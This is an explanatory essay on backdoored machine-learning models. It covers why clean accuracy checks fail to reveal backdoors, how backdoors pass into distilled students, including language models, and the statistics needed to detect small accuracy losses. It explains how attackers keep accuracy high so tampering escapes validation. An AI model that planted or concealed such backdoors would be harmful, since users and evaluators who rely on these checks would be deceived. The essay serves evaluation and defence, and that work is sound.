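# Clean accuracy as a measure of how well a backdoor is hidden, and why backdoored teachers and their students score well on it

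## Backdoored models and the accuracy check they are built to pass

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally. Researchers who study backdoored models almost always report clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model answers correctly, and many treat a high score as evidence that the backdoor is well hidden. Clean accuracy is also called benign accuracy or clean data accuracy, and is shortened to BA, CA, CDA or CACC.

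Most of the work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest probability is its answer. Developers fit it to a training set of examples whose correct labels they know. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on a test set (or validation set) of labelled examples held out of training.

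The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack. They trained a network to find US road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The backdoored network handled ordinary signs about as well as one trained without the backdoor, but it classified most stop signs that had a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

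### The acceptance test

Gu and colleagues had a particular customer in mind. Training a large network can take weeks of computation on many processors, so a user hands the job to an outside trainer. She specifies the network's architecture, supplies the training data and gets back the weights, the millions of numbers that fix what the network computes. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps a private validation set, D_valid, and accepts the returned model F only if

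A(F, D_valid) ≥ a*

where A is accuracy and a* is a target. The target might come from her knowledge of the field, from a simpler model that she trained in-house, or from a service agreement with the trainer.

An attacker who takes the trainer's place must therefore return weights that reach a* on data the attacker has never seen but give wrong answers on inputs with the trigger. The attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance in a targeted attack, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and accepts any wrong answer in an untargeted one.

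A backdoored model can score well on clean data and still misbehave on triggered inputs because accuracy is an average over the validation set, and none of the examples in that set carries the trigger. A network could misread every stop sign that has the trigger sticker on it without losing any validation accuracy. Gu and colleagues concluded from their experiments on handwritten digits that validation testing alone cannot detect the attack, because a validation set holds only clean images.

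The strictness of the test depends on how the user chose a*. Suppose she sets it at 85%, the accuracy of her small in-house model, while an honestly trained large network would have reached 90%. A backdoored network that scores 87% passes, although the backdoor has lowered its accuracy by three points. She cannot see the loss because she has no honest copy of the large network to compare it with, and if she had one, she would not need the trainer. Researchers who publish attacks do train such a copy, called a clean baseline, in the same way but without the backdoor. They report both scores, which in a case like this is a harder standard than the user's own.

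The same paper considers a user who downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. She can check its accuracy on the validation data that usually comes with it, or on any private data she has, and later check the adapted model on the new task. In 2017 she might have had few other ways to check it. Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, and found 22 linked entries with no checksum, a short code for verifying that a file is the one its author published. Another entry had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

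### How a condition for acceptance became a measure of stealth

*BadNets* treats clean accuracy as a requirement that the attacker has to meet. The paper calls its networks stealthy in the sense that they "escape standard validation testing" and have the same structure as an honestly trained network.

Later papers also used clean accuracy but made broader claims about what it shows. *BITE* (2022), on attacks against text classifiers, says that clean accuracy measures "the stealthiness of the attack at the model level". *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) divides the attacker's aims into a backdoor goal and a stealth goal, and defines the stealth goal as correct answers on every input without the trigger. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) says that the score "can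 reflect the stealthiness" of its attack. *CatBack* (2025), on tabular data, goes further and treats a high score as ensuring stealth. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), an evaluation of language models, interprets clean accuracy the same way.

Older attacks help explain the habit. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) sorts these attacks by objective: planting a backdoor, getting one particular test example misclassified, or lowering overall accuracy. According to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), lower test accuracy was the most common objective outside backdoor research. An attack with that objective fails the user's check by design. Gu and colleagues cited earlier work by Shen and others, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data could get a chosen class misclassified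 99% of the time. Anyone with a validation set would see the model performing badly and would be unlikely to use it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoor poisoning on small image datasets. Flipping training labels visibly damaged ordinary performance. Backdoor poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and the model with that largest drop still gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images. A backdoor is therefore harder to notice than label flipping, and *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) uses the same comparison with conventional poisoning to justify clean accuracy as a measure of how well a backdoor is hidden.

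High clean accuracy distinguishes a backdoor from crude sabotage, but plenty of other tampering would pass the same check. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* points out that accuracy-lowering attacks tend to work only on simple models such as linear classifiers, since a more expressive model can memorise the bad examples and still do well on clean data. An attack that causes a single image to be misclassified changes one answer in a 10,000-image test set, which lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

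*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the literature for defining stealth inconsistently. It defines stealth as the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one under any relevant inspection. Nobody can observe this property directly, because no finite set of tests covers every inspection. The paper's stealth metrics include changes to the input, to the model's internal representations and to its weights. They don't include clean accuracy, which the paper reports in a separate table as part of how well each attack performed. That seems the better place for it. A low score would give a backdoor away, so a high score is necessary for stealth, but it covers only the accuracy check that the user in *BadNets* carries out.

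### Attack success rate

Clean accuracy cannot show that a model has a backdoor in the first place. For that, researchers add the trigger to test inputs and count:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer ÷ all triggered inputs

A successful backdoor needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) states this as two conditions. The model must give the right label on clean inputs with probability at least 1 − ε and the target label on triggered inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small.

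Either condition is easy to meet alone. An ordinary model with no backdoor meets the condition on clean inputs, and a model that answers "speed limit" to every picture has an attack success rate of 100%. Papers therefore report both figures together, and the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues shows how reading only one can mislead. In one of their runs, which used BppAttack on a ten-class image dataset, the backdoored model scored 88.3% on clean inputs, compared with 87.7% for the clean baseline. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the backdoor was perfectly hidden, but its attack success rate was 1.02%, so the attack had barely implanted one. Success rates were below 60% in 15 of the 76 configurations they analysed.

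Papers define the attack success rate differently, so a rate of 90% may describe rather different things in two papers. *BITE* and Shejwalkar and colleagues count only test inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Without that restriction, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because it would label the target class correctly. The attack in Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum's *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) can aim at any class, so the paper averages the success rate over all of them. In its jailbreak tests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts an attack as successful when the language model does not refuse a harmful request.

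### Distillation, and why people distil models they did not train

Many users who download a large model use it as a teacher to train a smaller model, called the student, and never deploy the teacher itself. This is called distillation, a name that goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

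In ordinary training, each example comes with a hard label, which names only the correct class. In distillation, the student also learns from soft labels, the teacher's probabilities over all the classes. The ratios between the wrong classes' probabilities teach the student something about which things look alike, which it can't learn from a hard label. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot.

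The trouble is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the interesting ratios sit among numbers too small to influence training. A parameter called the temperature, τ, corrects this. The network computes a raw score z for each class (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

At τ = 1 this is the usual softmax formula. Take made-up logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. The probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005% at τ = 1, and 77%, 17% and 6% at τ = 4. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from. The student and teacher use the same raised temperature during training, and the finished student uses τ = 1.

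The student then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, averaged over the training examples. In the form that Wang and Zhao give:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, true label) + α · τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE is cross-entropy, which for a hard label equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two softened distributions. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly and grows as they diverge. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the student ignores the teacher, and at α = 1 it ignores the true labels. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. (Readers who compare papers should check the convention, since Cheng and colleagues write the loss with α on the true-label term.)

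Raising the temperature τ shrinks the gradients of the teacher term, which are used to adjust the student's weights, roughly in proportion to 1/τ². One factor of 1/τ comes from dividing the logits by τ, and the other from the smaller gap between the teacher's and student's softened distributions. Multiplying the teacher term by τ² offsets this, so a developer can try different temperatures without also changing how much the teacher influences the student.

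Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors on handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when they trained it on hard labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers adjusted a single number in it. They chose that adjustment on the test set itself, which inflates the second figure. Soft labels can therefore pass on knowledge about inputs that the student never sees. An attacker would need this too, because the user's own data contain no triggers.

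People distil other people's models mainly to save money. Large models cost so much to train that, as Schneider and colleagues note, a developer trains one once and others reuse it many times. They are also expensive to run. Cheng and colleagues describe a user who distils a large language model into a lighter one for a single task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Wang and Zhao describe a practitioner who takes a teacher from a site such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Zenodo and distils it into a model small enough for a phone or a small connected device. These sites may scan uploaded files for malicious code, but they often lack the resources to audit how the models behave.

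Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full control over the teacher and none over the distillation. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), the victim trains the student on clean data only, and the attacker cannot interfere with the training or choose the student's architecture. Many backdoors do not survive distillation. With older kinds of trigger, Cheng and colleagues saw attack success fall from 100% in the teacher to under 20% in the students, although their own method and that of Wang and Zhao transferred far better. A reader therefore needs the clean accuracy and attack success rate for both the teacher and the student. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, for the teacher she downloaded and the student she plans to deploy. In some published results, the student's clean accuracy is higher than the teacher's.

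## How clean accuracy is compared, and how small a loss it can reveal

If a teacher scores 94.7% on 10,000 test images and its student scores 94.9%, the student classifies 20 more images correctly. Two networks without backdoors, trained in the same way, often differ by more than that. To interpret such a gap, a reader needs to know which models the paper compares and how much their scores vary by chance.

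### Four forms of the measure

Let A_b be the clean accuracy of the backdoored model and A_c that of the clean baseline. Papers use clean accuracy in four forms:

| Form | Formula | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | A_b ≥ a* | Labelled clean data and a target a* |
| Drop, in percentage points | A_c − A_b | A clean baseline as well |
| Relative decrease | (A_c − A_b) ÷ A_c | A clean baseline as well |
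| Target-class accuracy | correct answers on clean inputs of class t ÷ all clean inputs of class t | The attacker's target class t, and a clean baseline to compare with |

The user's acceptance test is a threshold, the only form she can apply with nothing but her own data.

Authors often write a drop in percentage points with a percent sign, which readers can easily mistake for a relative decrease. Shejwalkar and colleagues call their attack "highly stealthy" because it lowers clean accuracy by less than 1.5%. Their results show that they mean points, because the largest fall, from 85.4% to 83.9%, is 1.5 points but a relative decrease of 1.8%.

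In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) call the relative decrease the "benign accuracy decrease", or BAD. They prefer it to the raw score, which also depends on how good the clean model was. For example, Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoored model scored only 71.6% on CIFAR-100, a hard set of small photographs in a hundred classes, but their clean model also scored 71.6%, so the low score is not a sign of damage from the backdoor.

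For accurate models, the drop in percentage points and the relative decrease in accuracy are nearly the same number. A 2-point drop is a relative decrease of 2.1% if accuracy starts at 95%, and 4% if it starts at 50%. Neither figure makes clear how many more mistakes the model makes. When accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, which is 40% more errors.

### Losses in a single class

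Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of test images in each class. If all classes are equally common, a 5-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 points with ten classes and 0.05 points with a hundred.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report target-class accuracy for this reason among others. In one of their experiments, on the ten-class image set STL10, their attack lowered accuracy on the target class from 88.8% to 85.8% and overall accuracy from 88.1% to 87.8%, which is exactly the overall drop that a 3-point loss in one of ten equal classes would produce. They attribute the loss to the training algorithm, FlexMatch, which uses fewer examples of a class the more confident the model is about it. The trigger made the model more confident about the target class, so it trained on fewer examples of that class. In another experiment, on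 photographs of house numbers, target-class accuracy fell by 2.4 points and overall accuracy did not change.

The road-sign experiment in the previous section had a bigger loss of this kind. One backdoored network scored 89.3% overall, compared with 90.0% for the clean network, but it scored 82.9% on ordinary speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, where the clean network scored 88.3%. A second backdoored network, with a different sticker as its trigger, scored 2.9 points below the clean network overall and 12 points below it on speed-limit signs.

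Clifford and colleagues give this attack a BAD of 2.4%, with a range from −2.5% to 13.6% (a negative value means the backdoored model did better). These numbers match the class-by-class results. The 13.6% is the 12-point fall on speed-limit signs divided by 88.3%, and the 2.4% is the average of nine decreases, for three classes in each of three networks. The average for the same networks is about 1.3% when calculated from overall accuracy. Clifford and colleagues advise caution with their comparison because the papers used different models, datasets and triggers. The choice between class accuracies and overall accuracy is another reason for caution.

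### Sampling error

A model's accuracy on a fixed test set is an exact measure of how often it is right on those images. Users want to know how it will do on other images of the same kind, and the test set is only a sample of those. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises evaluators, in a 2026 report on the statistics of AI evaluation, to state which of the two they mean, since each needs its own estimate of uncertainty.

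For the second question, the standard error of an accuracy A measured on n images is

SE = √(A(1 − A) ÷ n)

At 94.7% on 10,000 images this is 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 94.3% to 95.1%. If two models with about this accuracy each take a separate test of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.32 points

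Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried three attacks on ordinary supervised training with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. The backdoored models scored 94.7%, 94.6% and 94.5%. The paper lists no clean model alongside them, so readers can only compare the attacks with each other. The largest gap is less than two-thirds of a standard error.

How many images would it take to detect a real drop of 0.2 points? Researchers usually plan for a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when there is one. The second figure is called the power of the test. The number of images per model is then about

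n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2A(1 − A) ÷ δ²

where δ is the drop to be detected, as a fraction. With A at 0.947 and δ at 0.002, n comes to about 197,000, nearly twenty times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. With 10,000 images per model, the smallest drop that the test would catch 80% of the time is about 0.9 points. A 1.5-point drop would therefore be fairly easy to detect with a clean baseline and a test set of that size, which makes "highly stealthy" a generous description.

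A loss confined to one class is easier to detect in that class's accuracy than in overall accuracy. Suppose accuracy on one of ten classes, with 1,000 test images, falls from 94.7% to 89.7%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the fall is more than four standard errors. Overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, which is only about one and a half of its own standard errors. An evaluator who doesn't know the target class has to check all ten, and should then require a fall of about 2.8 standard errors in any one class instead of 1.96, but this loss would still exceed that threshold.

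### Testing both models on the same images

The calculation for two separate tests is too pessimistic for most papers, because both models usually take the same test. Most images are easy enough for both models to get right, and a few are so hard that both get them wrong. Neither kind helps to show which model is better. McNemar's test leaves them out and uses two counts:

b = images that only the clean baseline gets right
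c = images that only the backdoored model gets right

The drop is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c) ÷ n. Dividing one by the other gives the test statistic

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of 10,000 images, or 400 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √400 ÷ 10,000, or 0.20 points, compared with 0.32 points for separate tests. A drop of 0.2 points would mean that only the clean baseline is right on 210 of those images (b) and only the backdoored model is right on the other 190 (c). This gives z = 1.0, so the drop could easily be due to chance. To reach significance at the 5% level, the clean baseline would have to be right on about 40 more of the 400 images than the backdoored model, a drop of 0.4 points.

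Pairing also reduces the number of images needed to detect a 0.2-point drop with 80% power, from 197,000 per model to about 78,000, which is still far more than most test sets contain. If the two models disagreed on only 1% of images, about 20,000 would be enough. In *ImpNet*, the attacker's compiler adds the backdoor without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs, so b and c are both zero and there is no loss to detect.

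Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, which also covers scores other than right and wrong:

SE(difference)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The more the same questions are hard for both models, the more pairing reduces the standard error of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about equal to the standard error of one model's score on most benchmarks. For the image classifiers here, that would be 0.22 points, close to the 0.20 in the example.

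A reader can't run McNemar's test from the two published accuracies alone, because it compares the models' answers on each image. Authors have those answers and could publish b and c, the numbers of images that only one model or only the other classifies correctly, in a few characters.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test can show that one backdoored network is less accurate than one clean network, but not that the backdoor is the reason. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing only the random seed that determines them also produces a network with a slightly different score.

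Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points. The luckiest run beat the unluckiest by 1.4 points. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of network on three datasets, 50 times each, and found a wider range of spreads. For repeated runs on a fixed test set, Huang gives the smallest detectable difference as about

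(1.96 + 0.84) × √((s_A² + s_B²) ÷ n)

where s_A and s_B are the two models' standard deviations between runs and n is now the number of runs per model. The last column below applies this formula to some of Huang's results, assuming that the backdoored model varies as much as the clean one.

| Dataset and network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per model to detect a 0.2-point drop |
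|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.68% | 0.14 points | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 93.68% | 0.23 points | 21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.04% | 0.24 points | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | 70.06% | 0.46 points | 83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.42% | 0.27 points | 29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 67.82% | 0.69 points | 187 |

Eight runs seems very few next to 197,000 images, but Jordan's results help explain the comparison. Some test images are classified correctly in almost every run, while others vary from run to run like tosses of a biased coin. One image was right in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Both were right in 21.8%, almost exactly the product of the two rates, so the errors were close to independent. Independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Each new run gives every image a fresh outcome, so the average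 over several runs gets close to each image's true rate.

Those figures also imply that exactly one of two clean runs is right on a little over 4% of the images, which is why the McNemar example used 4%. The paired standard error (about 0.20 points) and the spread of the difference between two single runs (√2 × 0.149 = 0.21 points) are therefore largely the same noise, and an evaluator who adds them together counts most of it twice.

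Jordan estimated that accuracy varies between runs by only 0.033 points on the whole population of such images, of which the test set is a sample. A network that was lucky on the test set is therefore hardly better on new images than one that was unlucky. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. An author who trains several backdoored networks and publishes the best one will report a higher clean accuracy, but users who test it on their own images will see almost none of the gain.

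Wang points out that rerunning a model on the same questions doesn't account for the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Eight runs per model can establish a 0.2-point drop on the CIFAR-10 test images, but the drop may be different on other images, depending on how evenly the backdoor's damage is spread.

Some kinds of training are much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points between runs, nearly all of it from real differences in quality. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so comparing one backdoored run with one clean run would reveal almost nothing about a small loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found similar instability on a language benchmark of 1,000 questions, where variation between training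 runs was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points.

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 training runs each, 18,600 in total, and note that most studies of variation between runs use three to ten. For image classifiers, they found no correlation between average accuracy and spread, so high accuracy doesn't imply stable accuracy. They also cite work by Pham and others in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and the accuracy of a single class by up to 52.4%. Target-class accuracy can reveal a loss that overall accuracy hides, but a result from a single run may be due to chance.

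### One clean baseline for many attacks

Papers that test several attacks often compare them all with the same clean network, so chance variation in that network's accuracy affects every comparison. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points and the clean network lands 0.3 points below its average. About one run in 44 would fall at least that far below. Five attacks that each lower accuracy by 0.2 points will then appear, on average, to raise it by 0.1. These five results are not independent evidence that the attacks are harmless, because they all depend on the same clean run. If the clean network instead lands above its average, the comparison exaggerates the loss from every attack.

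To correct this, the authors have to train the clean network again, preferably more times than for any single attack. Training more backdoored networks won't help. If k attacks share a baseline and accuracy varies equally between runs for all the models, a fixed total number of runs gives the most precise comparisons when the baseline gets √k times as many runs as each attack. With four attacks, that means twice as many clean runs as runs per attack.

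A result from Shejwalkar and colleagues may be an example. They trained a house-number classifier with FlexMatch and report the median of five runs for each version. The clean model scored 85.4%. Models subjected to three older attacks scored 88.9%, 86.1% and 86.8%, and the model subjected to their own attack scored 83.9%. The test set has 26,032 images, so sampling error can't explain the 3.5-point gap between the clean model and the highest-scoring attacked one. The three older attacks had success rates of 2.2% or less, so the models they produced were close to clean. Those models average 87.3%. Measured against that average, the new attack lowers accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 1.5, well over the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues give for their attacks. It is also possible that the three models were lucky, or that this kind of training is erratic. More clean runs would help decide between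 these explanations.

Luck can also affect the result of a single attack. On CIFAR-10 with another algorithm, FixMatch, the same paper reports 91.1% accuracy for the clean model and 93.5% for the backdoored one. The authors suspect that the trigger helped the model learn the target class. But accuracy on that class rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%, which accounts for 0.01 of the 2.4-point gain. The rest came from the other nine classes, which either improved for some other reason or scored higher partly by luck.

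Repeating runs can take a long time. Shejwalkar and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for a supervised CIFAR-10 run and 28 hours for one with FixMatch. Eight clean and eight backdoored runs would take four hours with supervised training and nearly 19 days with FixMatch. On CIFAR-100, a FixMatch run took six days, and they trained each model once.

### Error bars, and how to support a claim of no loss

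Most recent guidance on error bars is about evaluations of language models, but much of it also applies to classifiers, since accuracy is an average of right and wrong answers in both. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, using paired differences to compare models, and calculating before the experiment whether the test is large enough. The standard error also has to account for questions that come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44, and the corrected one gave 1.34. Photographs from a car-mounted camera can be related in the same way, because several may show the same sign.

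Common practice falls short of this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired and grouped comparisons, notes that many standard language test sets are too small for the effects researchers claim to find. NIST has drafted a guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened to comments until March 31, 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors.

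Researchers who present a backdoor usually want to show that it causes no loss of clean accuracy. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that, because with a small enough test set even a large loss is not significant. A better way is to choose a margin in advance, say 0.5 points, and show that the whole plausible range for the drop lies below it. Suppose the measured drop is 0.2 points. With one run of each model and a paired standard error of 0.20, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.53 points, just above the margin. With eight runs of each model and a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs, the limit on that test set is about 0.32 points, which is below the margin.

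*A Calibrated Instrument* describes a method with limits fixed in advance and a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model to see what result the procedure gives when nothing has changed. For clean accuracy, the equivalent test compares clean networks trained with different seeds. If their accuracies differ by as much as those of the clean and backdoored networks, the comparison has not detected an effect of the backdoor.

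### Users without a baseline

A person who downloads a model can measure A_b but usually can't measure A_c. She could compare A_b with the accuracy the uploader advertises, but an attacker can advertise the backdoored model's own score, so the two will match.

She could also look up what similar networks score, but ordinary training choices affect those scores a lot. In Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds often scored around 90.5% or 91.0%. Jordan's nine-layer residual network averaged 94.42% on the same dataset. When similar networks differ this much, she couldn't tell from their scores whether a backdoor had lowered accuracy by a full point.

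Even if she knew exactly how accurate a model without a backdoor would be, her test set might be too small to reveal a small loss. With 1,000 labelled images and an expected accuracy of 94.7%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so accuracy would have to drop by about 2 points for her to have an 80% chance of noticing.

If she distils the downloaded model, she can't tell whether the student's accuracy is normal either. She would need to compare it with a control student distilled in the same way from a clean teacher, which she doesn't have.

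## Why a backdoored teacher can match a clean model

Take a clean classifier f and build a second classifier g from it. When an input carries the trigger, g gives the attacker's target label. On every other input, g copies f. The two can disagree only on inputs that carry the trigger, so

|A(f) − A(g)| ≤ q

where A is clean accuracy and q is the share of ordinary inputs that happen to carry the trigger. (A test set is clean because nobody has added the trigger to it, but an ordinary image may contain the same pattern by accident.) For an artificial patch in a fixed place, q is close to zero. If none of 10,000 ordinary images contains the patch, q is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

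The actual drop is usually smaller than q. On the inputs that carry the trigger, g loses the answers that f had right, but it is correct whenever the true label is the attacker's target:

A(f) − A(g) = q × (a − t)

Here a is the accuracy of f on those inputs and t is the share of them that belong to the target class. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in 0.2% of ordinary film reviews, and the target class is "positive". If f correctly classifies 90% of the reviews that contain the phrase, and half of those that contain it are positive, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

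On inputs without the trigger, g also copies the probabilities that f assigns to each class. A developer who distilled g on such inputs would get the same soft labels as from f.

### A trigger detector beside a classifier

Gu and colleagues draw this construction as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the attacker's answer if the second network detects the trigger. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they put the trigger in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so q was zero on their data. An attacker who could deliver both networks would lose no clean accuracy.

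But the user in their scenario specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network. One network has to do both jobs, and the bound doesn't guarantee that it can or that training will find the weights to do it.

On handwritten digits, the backdoored networks nearly matched the accuracy of a clean network, which scored 99.5%. The researchers trained 90 backdoored networks, one for each pair of a true digit and a wrong answer. Their error rates on ordinary digits ranged from 0.05 points below the clean network's to 0.17 points above it. The midpoint of that range is six extra mistakes on 10,000 test digits, a difference that slight luck in the clean network's training could explain. In another attack, which made the network answer every triggered digit with the next one up, the average error on ordinary digits was 0.03 points lower than the clean network's.

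The road-sign networks varied more. With a flower sticker as the trigger, clean accuracy was 0.2 points higher than the clean network's. With a yellow square, it was 0.7 points lower when the attacker wanted stop signs classified as speed-limit signs, but 3.6 points lower when the attacker gave each triggered sign a randomly chosen wrong label. The trigger was the same in both cases, so q cannot explain the difference. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising the poisoned examples one by one, which may be why they lowered clean accuracy more.

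Gu and colleagues also examined the trained networks and found parts that resembled the detector in their drawing. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. In a road-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present.

The separation was probably not perfect. In a later experiment, the researchers amplified these neurons and then retrained the network's final layers to classify Swedish road signs. Clean accuracy on the Swedish signs was 74.9% without amplification, 68.3% at a factor of 20 and 59.4% at a factor of 100. Amplifying neurons that do not activate on ordinary images would not have changed these scores, so the neurons must have responded to some ordinary Swedish signs.

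### Few poisoned examples, and an easy pattern

Training minimises the average loss over all the examples, and usually only a few of them are poisoned. If their share is ρ, then

average loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on clean examples + ρ × loss on poisoned examples

The losses on clean and poisoned examples can't be negative, so the average loss on clean examples is at most the overall average divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of examples that are poisoned. If 5% are poisoned, the clean loss can exceed the overall average by at most 5.3%, so a network can't reach a low average loss by learning the trigger and neglecting its ordinary task. The limit is looser when more examples are poisoned, and Gu and colleagues found that the error on ordinary digits rose as they added more poisoned images.

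The trigger is also easy to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked training loss under nine attacks. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). This drop was fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. The result is plausible when the trigger is a patch that always looks the same and has the same label, since a network has to learn far more to recognise a cat.

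Learning the trigger quickly helps clean accuracy because cross-entropy produces almost no gradient for an example whose label the network already predicts with high confidence. After that, the poisoned examples hardly change the weights, and the rest of training improves performance on the ordinary task.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found the same pattern in most but not all cases. For some networks trained with the BadNets attack, the loss was no lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones. BadNets usually lowers clean accuracy very little, so fast learning can't fully explain why backdoored models stay accurate on clean data.

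### Spare capacity

A network also needs enough capacity to learn the backdoor as a second task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a measure of this called memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs a learner can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. They prove that in their setting, an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this number is at least one for the kinds of trigger available.

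A linear classifier, the simplest example, computes a weighted sum of the input's d numbers and answers according to its sign. If ordinary inputs vary in only s of the d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, if 60 pixels are dark in every ordinary digit image, the classifier's weights on those pixels don't affect its answers on ordinary digits, so an attacker can use them for a trigger.

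Capacity can be positive even when ordinary inputs cover the whole input space. For example, suppose each classifier divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with alternating labels. If the true rule changes label s times and the learner allows up to d changes, the learner's capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because relabelling one isolated point takes two extra changes.

Capacity is zero for a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through the origin if ordinary inputs fill a convex region around the origin. Tilting the boundary to change any label also changes the labels of some ordinary inputs.

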